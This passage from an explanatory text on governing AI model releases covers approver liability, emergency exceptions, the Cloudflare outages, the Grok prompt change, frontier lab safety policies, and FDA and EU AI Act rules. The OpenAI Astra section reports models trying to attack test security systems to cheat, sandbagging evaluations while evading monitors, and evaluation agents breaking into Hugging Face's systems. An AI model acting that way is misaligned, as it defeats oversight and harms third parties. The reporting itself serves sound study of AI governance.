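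Neither article settles who must compensate the cardholders. Negligence law may do so, and Htin explains a test that courts often use, the *Learned Hand formula*. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an incident like the one with version 57 costs cardholders and shops €200,000 and happens in one year out of four. *P* × *L* is then €50,000 a year. By this standard, the issuer was negligent if testing on new cards would have cost €20,000 a year and it didn't do it. Studying each of the year's 15,600 candidates for an hour would cost €780,000 at €50 an hour. This fault alone wouldn't justify that expense, so the approver acted reasonably in not doing so.

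Htin warns that when nobody can explain how a model failed, judges may infer from the harm that someone was careless. He proposes that companies deploying a model should have to design oversight around what people can actually do, and train staff to recognise failures. If the model caused unexplained harm, a court would presume its developer negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised technical standard. Both deployers and developers would have to monitor the system and report serious failures.

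The EU's Product Liability Directive contains a related presumption, which helps victims who can't inspect the model. As Htin describes it, a court must presume that an AI system caused the harm if the system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to explain how. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as logs. However, a developer can pass Htin's test of following a standard by completing all the required documents without looking for the fault that caused the harm.

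### Does naming an approver help?

Supporters of human oversight hope that a named person will take more care and add safeguards. UK bank regulators rely on a similar incentive when they hold named senior managers to account. Elish, and Chiodo and colleagues, fear that the named person will instead shield a faulty system and its designers from blame. If the issuer disciplined the approver of version 57 and closed the case, the next approver's test data would still leave out new cards.

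Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on what the named person controls. Fear of blame can lead a manager to slow the pipeline or a designer to add a test. An approver with eight minutes for a review can protect herself mainly by rejecting more models, both good and bad. Htin describes a similar bind for social workers who use predictive algorithms. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

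The issuer could instead collect three signatures, each for something the signer controls.

| Signer | Statement |
|---|---|
| Gate's designer | Which customers and faults the tests cover, and which they leave out |
| Manager | How many candidates will arrive, and how many hours reviewers have for them |
| Approver | What she examined, and what doubts she has |

More signatures can also divide responsibility among so many people that nobody answers for the result. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this the *problem of many hands*. Having each signer make a separate statement reduces the danger because an investigator can check whether each one was true.

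Holding the approver to her statement is fair only if her refusal stops the release. A more senior person could overrule her, but only in writing and under their own name. She also needs the designer's list of gaps before she decides, and enough time to check whatever she certifies. If she gets only two minutes, the form should record only that she confirmed the test results.

The registry should keep the approver's doubts beside her approval, in a form nobody can edit. After a failure, the missing test will seem obvious to everyone, and a dated note can show who knew about it at the time. The note could also count against her if it showed that she knew about the missing cards and approved the model without telling anyone.

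Compensation should normally come from the issuer, or from the model's supplier if it concealed a limitation. Htin cites the principle, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For version 57 that was the issuer, which could have tested new cards for €20,000 a year. An issuer that has to compensate customers for wrongful declines will still have a reason to add that test after the approver has left the company.

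## How do exceptions, deadlines and ungated routes weaken a gate?

Version 57 went through the issuer's gates, but some harmful changes don't. Staff may bypass a gate in a declared emergency, or a change may reach customers by a route that no gate covers. Managers may also relax a gate's original rule when it is about to stop a release they want.

### When waiting costs more than skipping a test

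Suppose a gang discovers on a Friday night that the issuer's scorer clears almost any payment at one online ticket shop, and the issuer starts losing €40,000 an hour. An engineer soon has a fix, but the usual tests, sign-off and canary take three days, during which the issuer would lose almost €2.9 million. If the fix has a one in ten chance of being faulty, and a faulty fix would cost €1 million in wrongly declined payments, the expected cost of releasing it untested is €100,000.

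The issuer should still keep the quick checks. A half-hour canary costs another €20,000 in fraud, but it saves €50,000 on average if it catches half of all faulty fixes.

Controls can also slow repairs. Cloudflare, which runs a network that carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks, had two large outages in late 2025. In both, according to Cloudflare (2026), its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed to fix the problem.

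An emergency procedure settles in advance who may bypass a gate and how far. The issuer's might look like this:

1. A named duty manager, who did not write the fix, authorises it and records the reason.
2. The engineers change as little as possible. In this case they block large payments at the ticket shop and leave the scorer alone.
3. They run every check that takes less than an hour, and confirm that they can undo the change.
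4. The exception expires after 72 hours. By then, a permanent fix must have passed the normal gates, or a more senior manager must have signed an extension.
5. Within two weeks, someone from another team reviews the decision.

If software automatically removed the block when the 72 hours ended, the fraud could resume at three in the morning, so the duty manager should get a warning several hours earlier.

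The reviewer asks whether the emergency was real, whether the skipped gates would have found anything, and whether the temporary change is still in place. Krebs on Security (2025) published similar questions for companies that had worked around Cloudflare's November outage, including who approved emergency changes to internet routing, whether anyone set up new services "just for now", and whether there is a plan to unwind them.

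People also need to practise using emergency access. Cloudflare's *break glass* procedures let certain employees raise their own access rights in a serious incident. Before the outages, only a handful of people could use these procedures, which gave access to few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to get into 18 key services, and more than 200 employees took part in a drill in April 2026. Wider emergency access also lets more people bypass the gates, so the issuer would want every use recorded in a log that the users can't edit.

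### How exceptions become normal

The issuer's next exception might be for a fix that has to go out before a holiday weekend, and the one after that for a marketing launch. Most of these releases will do no harm, because most candidates are good. Suppose exceptions skip only the human review, and 3.4% of the candidates that would have reached it are bad. The issuer then has an even chance of making 20 exceptions in a row without releasing a bad candidate. Staff may take such a run as proof that the review is unnecessary, although 20 good releases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

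The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but each shuttle came back safely, and people at NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In Vaughan's account, they were mostly following accepted procedures rather than knowingly breaking rules, so punishing rule-breakers would not have solved the problem.

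Drift is even easier at a card issuer, where labels arrive so late that a bad release may never come to light.

The issuer can watch for drift with a few measures. The figures here are for an imaginary quarter.

| Measure | Result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exception rate | 12 of 200 changes (6%) | A low rate may mean that people have stopped recording exceptions |
| Age of open exceptions | Three open, for 10, 40 and 160 days | An average of closed exceptions would leave these out |
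| Share later reviewed | 6 of 12 (50%) | Reviewers may approve everything |

The exception rate may rise because there are more attacks or because the normal gates have become too slow, and the recorded reasons help to show which. If eight of the 12 exceptions blocked payments at a particular shop, the issuer should build a short, permanent gate for shop blocks, with its own test and approver. The exception rate would then fall without anyone having to ignore a real emergency.

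To find unrecorded exceptions, the issuer can check every hour whether the hash of each file in use is on its list of approvals or its list of exceptions. A file on neither list went into use without a recorded approval or exception.

### Cloudflare's ungated file

Cloudflare gated new software releases by sending them first to employees' traffic and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. A release could revert automatically if something looked wrong. Settings and data files took a different route that reached the whole network within seconds.

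One of those files listed the features that a machine learning model uses to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes because bot operators change their methods quickly.

On 18 November 2025 at 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that built the feature file requested a table's columns without specifying the database, so after the change it also returned columns from a second one. The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file had more than 200, and the software that read it had room for only 200.

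This crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites with rules to block bots turned away genuine visitors.

A gradual change in one system can have sudden effects in another. The engineers were introducing the database change gradually, but whenever the query ran on an updated part of the database, it produced a bad file that went to the whole network. Five minutes later, a good file might replace it. The network kept failing and recovering, which led the engineers to suspect an attack.

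The engineers eventually stopped the automatic updates and sent out an old file by hand. The main failure lasted about three hours according to the timeline in Cloudflare's report, or two hours and ten minutes according to a later company post.

An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors reached customers, so even a canary of a few minutes would probably have stopped the file before it reached most of the network. A check that the file had no more than 200 features would have been even faster, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

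### An urgent fix and a harmless-looking change

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, before it had finished closing this gap. Engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), they began gradually releasing a change that let its firewall examine more of each request, then found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger amount. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off through the fast route.

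This triggered a bug that had been in the older traffic software for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected websites that accounted for about 28% of the traffic Cloudflare handled. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for the company's *killswitch*, which disables misbehaving firewall rules, but nobody had ever used it on this type of rule.

The apparently trivial change skipped the gate, although the urgent change to customers' protection went through one. People are likely to use the quick route for a change they believe is harmless, and the gate exists partly to test that belief. Emergency switches also need testing. The issuer could try its own switch on every type of rule in a test environment, so that the first use does not come during an attack.

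In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had completed its repairs. A new system called Snapstone bundles configuration changes and releases them in stages, with monitoring and automatic rollback. If the bot model's software can't read a new feature file, it now keeps using the old one, or lets traffic through if there is no old one. Cloudflare says these changes would have prevented both outages.

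That seems plausible for November, when a crash would have appeared at the first stage. The December fault would have been harder to catch because it affected only websites that used both the older software and a particular set of firewall rules, so a canary among customers without that combination would have missed it. Cloudflare also says that its configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", so some fast routes presumably remain.

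### An unreviewed change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

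xAI did have a gate, a code review for changes to the prompt. The company said that the person had circumvented it, but not who it was or how they did it. Evidently, someone with the right access could change the live prompt without the review.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on each change. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

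The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident, in February. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reproduces a post, later deleted, in which Igor Babuschkin of xAI described an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, thinking it would help. A rule against malicious changes won't stop unauthorised changes made with good intentions.

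Of the three remedies, the compulsory check addresses the cause most directly. Publication helps only if the published prompt is the one in use. In July 2025, Grok produced replies containing Nazi references, some of them unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on* (2025) reports that xAI traced the replies to an update in code upstream of the chatbot. xAI blamed instructions that included a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison found no such line in the history of the published prompts.

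Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when deploying it. The company could go further and make the chatbot's software refuse any instructions whose hash isn't on an approved list. This would work only if the software computed the hash from the complete text that reached the model, including anything upstream code had added.

Companies have good reason to want to change prompts quickly. OpenAI did so late on a Sunday night to restrain GPT-4o while it prepared a full rollback. But a quick change can still pass through a gate. Within minutes, a second employee could read the new prompt and a program could run it on a few hundred everyday questions. If Grok mentioned South Africa in an answer about business software, the employee would see it before release.

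### Changing the rule instead of the candidate

A deadline can weaken a gate even when no one bypasses it. Suppose the issuer wants to release a challenger before the Christmas shopping season. Its rule allows the share of cardholders with a wrongly declined payment to rise by at most 0.05 percentage points, but the confidence interval for the challenger extends to 0.07. If a manager raises the limit to 0.10, the challenger passes and the registry records an ordinary approval, so none of the exception measures changes.

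The manager may be right that the old limit was too strict. The issuer can consider that question separately from the deadline by applying the new limit only to later challengers. If it still wants to release this one, it can record an exception under the manager's name.

*Frontier AI laboratories*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, face this problem on a larger scale. They write many of their own release rules, judge their own models against them, and compete to release first.

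### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). The company dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

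Anthropic (2026) attributes the revision partly to weak evidence. Its models had come close to some thresholds, and it could not tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

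Anthropic also says that governments have been slow to act and that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, calls the highest of its security levels "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

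The issuer's emergency exception rests on similar reasoning, since waiting may do more harm than going ahead. But competition between laboratories has no end date, so the argument, if sound, supports a different permanent rule rather than an exception that ends after 72 hours, as the issuer's does. Anthropic adopted a different permanent rule.

Critics could object that a pledge to pause matters only when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, so a company that drops the pledge as that point approaches was never bound by it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, expected such complaints. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly answers a charge of bad faith, but it also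 means that the original gate was weaker than many readers had thought.

The old policy did have some effect. Anthropic says it led the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which were part of the safeguards it activated in May 2025. A company can therefore gain something from a rule it is free to change, at least while complying is not too difficult. Anthropic says a situation requiring it to pause alone "has not yet arisen", so it revised the rule before the rule had stopped a model. That is better than changing the rule for a particular model just before launch, but nobody will find out whether the company would have kept the pledge.

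Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. In February, it said its current models did not yet require such a review. It promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to meet it. This is the right principle, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether Anthropic follows it.

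By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision in under five months. Readers have to compare the text of the versions to tell whether the policy became stricter or looser.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy even a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability, provided that safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A "Critical" model must meet the same condition and also have safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends the safeguards.

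OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August 2026, said the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence, including a test in which the model used previously unknown security flaws to take control of a computer through its web browser. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

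OpenAI had delayed some of Astra's training and parts of its release to strengthen the safeguards. It also restricted access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities, at first to a small group of testers. Like a canary release, this limits exposure, but OpenAI presumably chose the testers for their trustworthiness or expertise, not to represent its users.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly by comparing it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with prompts designed to get round the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

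By the rule of three, a clean record in 100 such tests would still allow a true rate of 3%. The tests themselves may also be unreliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without detection. OpenAI stresses that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide its behaviour, and that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol overall.

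The release did not break OpenAI's written rule, because the rule depends on the word "sufficiently" and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time. Outsiders need dated copies of both versions to tell whether a later model passes because it is safer or because the standard has changed. Neither OpenAI's announcements nor Anthropic's account of its new policy names the person who made the final decision. If the card issuer approved a fraud scorer without naming who decided, the approval would not count as a sign-off.

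The delay itself followed an accident on an ungated route. In July, agents running an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which implies that they did not cover the evaluation. A gate at public release comes too late to prevent damage during testing. OpenAI has since added an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it internally.

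Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the stricter safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of the interrupted work would be defensive. A company that needs Astra to find a hole in its own software before an attacker does is in the same position as the issuer on Friday night.

OpenAI also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter safety and security requirements for them. OpenAI says it restarted a large run on 28 August, once the requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

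These pauses show that safety concerns can stop work at OpenAI for some weeks, even when that means losing training time. But the company set the requirements and judged when it had met them, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have waited as long if a competitor had been about to launch.

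## When does a change to a deployed model require a new review?

A change goes through the issuer's gates only if someone submits it. Retraining produces a new candidate, but other changes also affect customers. An analyst can lower the threshold for declining payments, and an engineer can rewrite the customer service assistant's prompt. The marketing department can start offering cards to students, whose spending appears rarely in the scorer's data. The supplier of the assistant's language model may update it without telling the issuer.

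The issuer can't afford to review every such change in full, so it needs *triggers*, rules that decide which changes get a new review.

A *change trigger* requires a new review based on what someone changed. The issuer might require a review for any new input but not for routine retraining. Engineers can apply such a rule before release without measuring anything, but it wastes time on harmless edits and misses supplier updates that the issuer doesn't know about.

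A *performance trigger* requires a new review when measured results move by a set amount, such as a two-point fall in the share of fraud caught. It can detect a supplier's update, but only after customers have started to receive the new answers, and only if the update affects something the issuer measures.

A *use trigger* calls for a new review when the model's use changes, including the decisions it influences, the people it is used to assess, and the people who act on its output. Offering cards to students would set it off even if the model file stayed the same. But someone has to notice the new use, and the people who introduce it may not think of it as a change to the model.

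Laws on AI use all three kinds of trigger, in different mixtures.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The maker of a medical device in the United States generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a device that changes every few years. But the median clearance for an AI device took 142 days in 2025, according to the consultancy Innolitics, so a maker that retrained its model every quarter would have a new version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one.

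A *predetermined change control plan* avoids this problem. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA authorises both together. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the maker can then make the planned changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, reported that the new edition dropped references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The recommendations are not binding, but a plan has three parts:

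1. The *Description of Modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. It also gives their expected frequency, and states whether software will install them automatically and whether every device will get the same version.
2. The *Modification Protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
3. The *Impact Assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

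A plan can cover retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, and some improvements for a particular group of patients. It can't change the device's intended use. The FDA also thinks most changes to the *indications for use*, which specify the condition and the patients the device is for, would be hard to judge in advance. It recommends that a plan include a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

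A maker that plans a change outside its plan has to assess it under the ordinary rules, and a significant change will probably need a new application. The same applies if the plan lists the change but the maker departs from the agreed method. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but needs a new application because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Selling a device that deviates from its plan would generally break the law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

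A mistake in a plan, such as leaving a group of patients out of the test data, affects every update made under that plan. The card issuer's signed rule for automatic approvals has the same problem.

### A retrained image classifier

Another of the FDA's examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays, so that radiologists can read the worrying images first. Suppose the original version detects 85% of misplaced tubes and correctly clears 90% of the other images. The maker's plan allows retraining on new X-rays of the same kind, subject to two conditions:

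- The 95% confidence interval for the share of misplaced tubes detected must lie entirely above 85%.
- The interval for the share of other images cleared must lie entirely above 88%.

The maker tests the retrained version on 800 images with misplaced tubes and 4,000 without, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. The retrained version detects 712 of the 800 (89%, interval 86.8% to 91.2%) and clears 3,580 of the 4,000 (89.5%, interval about 88.5% to 90.5%). Both results pass. The maker updates the instructions, tells users about the change, records it and releases the new version without applying to the FDA.

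If the new version had detected 696 misplaced tubes, its score would have been 87%, still higher than the original's. But the interval would have started at 84.7%, so the version would have failed. A maker must record a failure like this and abandon the change, unless the maker finds a cause unrelated to the plan.

If the maker uses the same X-rays to train the software to detect collapsed lungs as well, the maker needs a new application, because the plan covered only feeding tubes. This is true even if the software detects collapsed lungs just as accurately, since nobody has reviewed whether the tests suit the new task.

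*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The update was made under a plan that required the new version to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The maker also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

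### Few devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (17%) had predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Innolitics found plans in 30 of 295 clearances in 2025 (10%), and its *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports that 12 of 86 records from the second quarter of 2026 (14%) referred to one. Plans are uncommon in all three counts, but the counts may use different definitions, so they don't establish a trend. According to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), a research letter by Dabek and colleagues calls this low use a "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

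The law firm Ropes & Gray suggests some reasons a maker might not use a plan. A plan takes a lot of work before the maker knows which changes it will want, and in 2024 it was unclear whether this work would lead to faster updates. The FDA also encourages makers to ask for individual advice on difficult points, which could produce inconsistent answers. Some makers may find it easier to submit another application. In that same quarter of 2026, 12 devices went through a shorter procedure called a Special 510(k). The changes included new outputs and new groups of patients, and some of them would have been hard to cover in a plan.

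### When the supplier changes the model

A plan works best when the product's maker controls the model. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) points out that many products based on language models rely on another company's model, which may change after the product's release. The maker can't describe a change in its plan if the supplier hasn't announced it.

The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices on 18 August 2026 and is accepting comments until 19 October. The paper creates no new rules. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), it recognises that a device can change through its prompts, document search, safety filters or user interface as well as its model. The FDA is also considering accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.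 National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says this monitoring may need to include the supplier's underlying model.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that neither the guidance on plans nor the discussion paper specifies what evidence an update needs when a language model acts as the judge that selects it. It proposes that makers obtain an independent clinical evaluation of each such update, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether this is feasible or beneficial.

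To protect itself against silent updates, the card issuer can insist on a contract that gives it a fixed model version and notice before the supplier withdraws it. It can also rerun 500 stored customer questions every night and count how many answers differ in substance from the approved ones. Some answers will differ even without an update. If 6% normally do, the issuer would expect 30 changed answers a night, with a standard error of about five. An alarm set at 46 changed answers would rarely go off by chance, but it would detect an update that changed a further 10% of the answers. The issuer could then decide whether to give the new model a full review or return to the old version.

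### Substantial modification in the EU

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) observes that the US leaves rules on changing models to sector-specific agencies, whereas the EU sets general rules for high-risk systems in its AI Act. Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, a provider must put it through a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For many systems, the provider does this itself. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment.

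Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A drop in accuracy or robustness matters only if it would affect compliance.

The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that continues to learn after release if its provider determined them in advance and included them in the first assessment. This resembles the American plan, except that an FDA reviewer has to authorise the plan, while an EU provider that assesses its own system also judges its own list of future changes.

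Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring model, which the Act treats as high-risk. The supplier's assessment covers monthly retraining on repayment records, so those updates can go ahead without a new one. The lender then adds applicants' social media activity as an input. The supplier never assessed this change, which could affect the system's accuracy and data quality, so it is probably a substantial modification.

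Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. The same applies to a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose, or puts its own name on a high-risk system, unless a contract allocates the duties differently. The lender in this example would become a provider, even though it only meant to buy a model. The original supplier would normally still have to give the lender the information it needed.

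These duties have not yet begun. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists individually, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

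### One third of the original compute

Since August 2025, the Act has imposed separate duties on providers of *general-purpose models*, such as the language models behind chatbots. Thousands of companies *fine-tune* these models, which means training them further on their own examples. The Commission had to decide when fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a new model.

The European Commission's test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company modifying the model can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.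 Even when a modification meets the test, the company's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

If the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a company could use up to 10²⁴ to modify it without becoming a provider. A bank that fine-tuned the model on its customer service records might use 10²⁰, a ten-thousandth of the limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

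A company can usually check this rule from its own computing records, but computing power is a crude guide to behaviour. A short training run could teach a model to answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse, while a far longer one might only improve its Estonian. A new prompt can also change a model's behaviour without using any training compute.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has examined alternatives, including measuring the change directly and using proxies based on how the model was modified. Direct measurement compares the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. It is closer to what regulators care about, but they would have to choose the questions, and a company that knew them could train its model to keep those answers the same.

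The one-third criterion doesn't apply to the company that made the original model. Orrick explains that any further development by that company, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The company's existing duties continue, but no update, however large, creates a new model.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't set a numerical limit for a substantial modification, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write and publish their own criteria.

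New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The act's final version follows California's approach.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, dealt with systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan. It defined a substantial modification as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of unlawful discrimination. That would cover a small edit with serious effects, but a company would have to investigate the risk before it knew whether a change met the definition. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 to allow time to revise it, so the 2024 definition is an example of a possible trigger for a new review and may not be current law.

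### Two hard cases

Small updates can each be too minor to trigger a review, even if together they produce a very different model. An unchanged model can also become dangerous when someone uses it for a new purpose. The table applies the main rules to 200 small updates and to a new use.

| Rule | 200 small updates | Unchanged model, new use |
|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | No new application if every update follows the plan | New application if the use is significantly different |
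| EU rules for high-risk systems | No new assessment if the provider planned them | New assessment if the new use is high-risk |
| EU one-third criterion | May depend on whether the compute adds up | Not triggered |
| California's SB 53 | Depends on the developer's own criteria | Not triggered |

The FDA has thought about gradual change more than the other regulators here. Its guidance recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest version, which limits how much small losses add up. Many makers get clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, a competitor has to compare its device with the version before any planned changes, until the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application.

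Neither safeguard limits how much a model's individual answers can change. Suppose the original feeding-tube software misses 15% of misplaced tubes, and after 200 updates it still misses 15%, but in entirely different patients. It now gives a different answer for 30% of the misplaced tubes. If the new misses are concentrated in small children, doctors who have learned when to distrust the software will now misjudge when it is reliable.

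The EU's definition refers to "a change" and doesn't require providers to add small changes together. Suppose another company makes 200 updates to a general-purpose model, each using 0.5% of the original compute. Counted separately, none comes near the limit under the one-third criterion, but if the company has to add them up, it becomes a provider at the 67th update.

The card issuer can avoid this problem by comparing each update with the last version that had a full review, instead of the version it replaces. It runs both on the same day's payments and counts the decisions that differ. Suppose each update changes 20 decisions in a million and the changes rarely cancel out. If the issuer requires a full review when more than 1,000 decisions in a million differ, the 51st update will trigger one, and the 200 updates will get three in total.

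Suppose the issuer's managers notice that people with high fraud scores also tend to miss repayments, and they start using the scores for a new purpose, setting credit limits. The model file has the same hash, so a trigger based on changes to the file won't start a review. The model also catches fraud as well as it did before. But a cardholder who buys from unusual shops while travelling may now get a lower credit limit, and nobody has tested whether that is justified. Under the EU Act, the issuer may also have moved the model from an exempt use, detecting fraud, to a high-risk one, judging creditworthiness.

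A change of users can matter as much as a change of task. In one of the FDA's examples, software analyses photographs of skin lesions for primary care staff, and its maker needs to submit a new application to offer it directly to patients. The analysis stays the same, but a patient who gets a falsely reassuring answer has no clinician there to question it.

The issuer can make new uses visible by listing the approved ones in the model registry and giving each program that requests scores its own access key. The credit department would have to request a key for its program to use the fraud scorer, which would trigger a review. This wouldn't stop someone from copying scores out of a spreadsheet or detect a gradual shift in customers, such as a rise in students from 1% of cardholders to 12%. To detect such shifts, the issuer can measure each group's share of cardholders monthly and review the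 scorer when a group grows well beyond its share of the test data.

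## How do banks review a growing inventory of models?

A large bank may keep track of thousands of models, which estimate credit losses, set prices, detect fraud and calculate how much capital the bank needs. US regulators have had written guidance on examining credit-scoring models since 1997. In 2011 they issued guidance on models of all kinds. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises national banks, explained that this was needed because a bank can lose money on decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. The guidance strongly emphasised *validation*, a review by people who neither built the model nor use it. Banks therefore have longer experience than most companies with large-scale independent review overseen by outside examiners.

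### From inventory to revalidation

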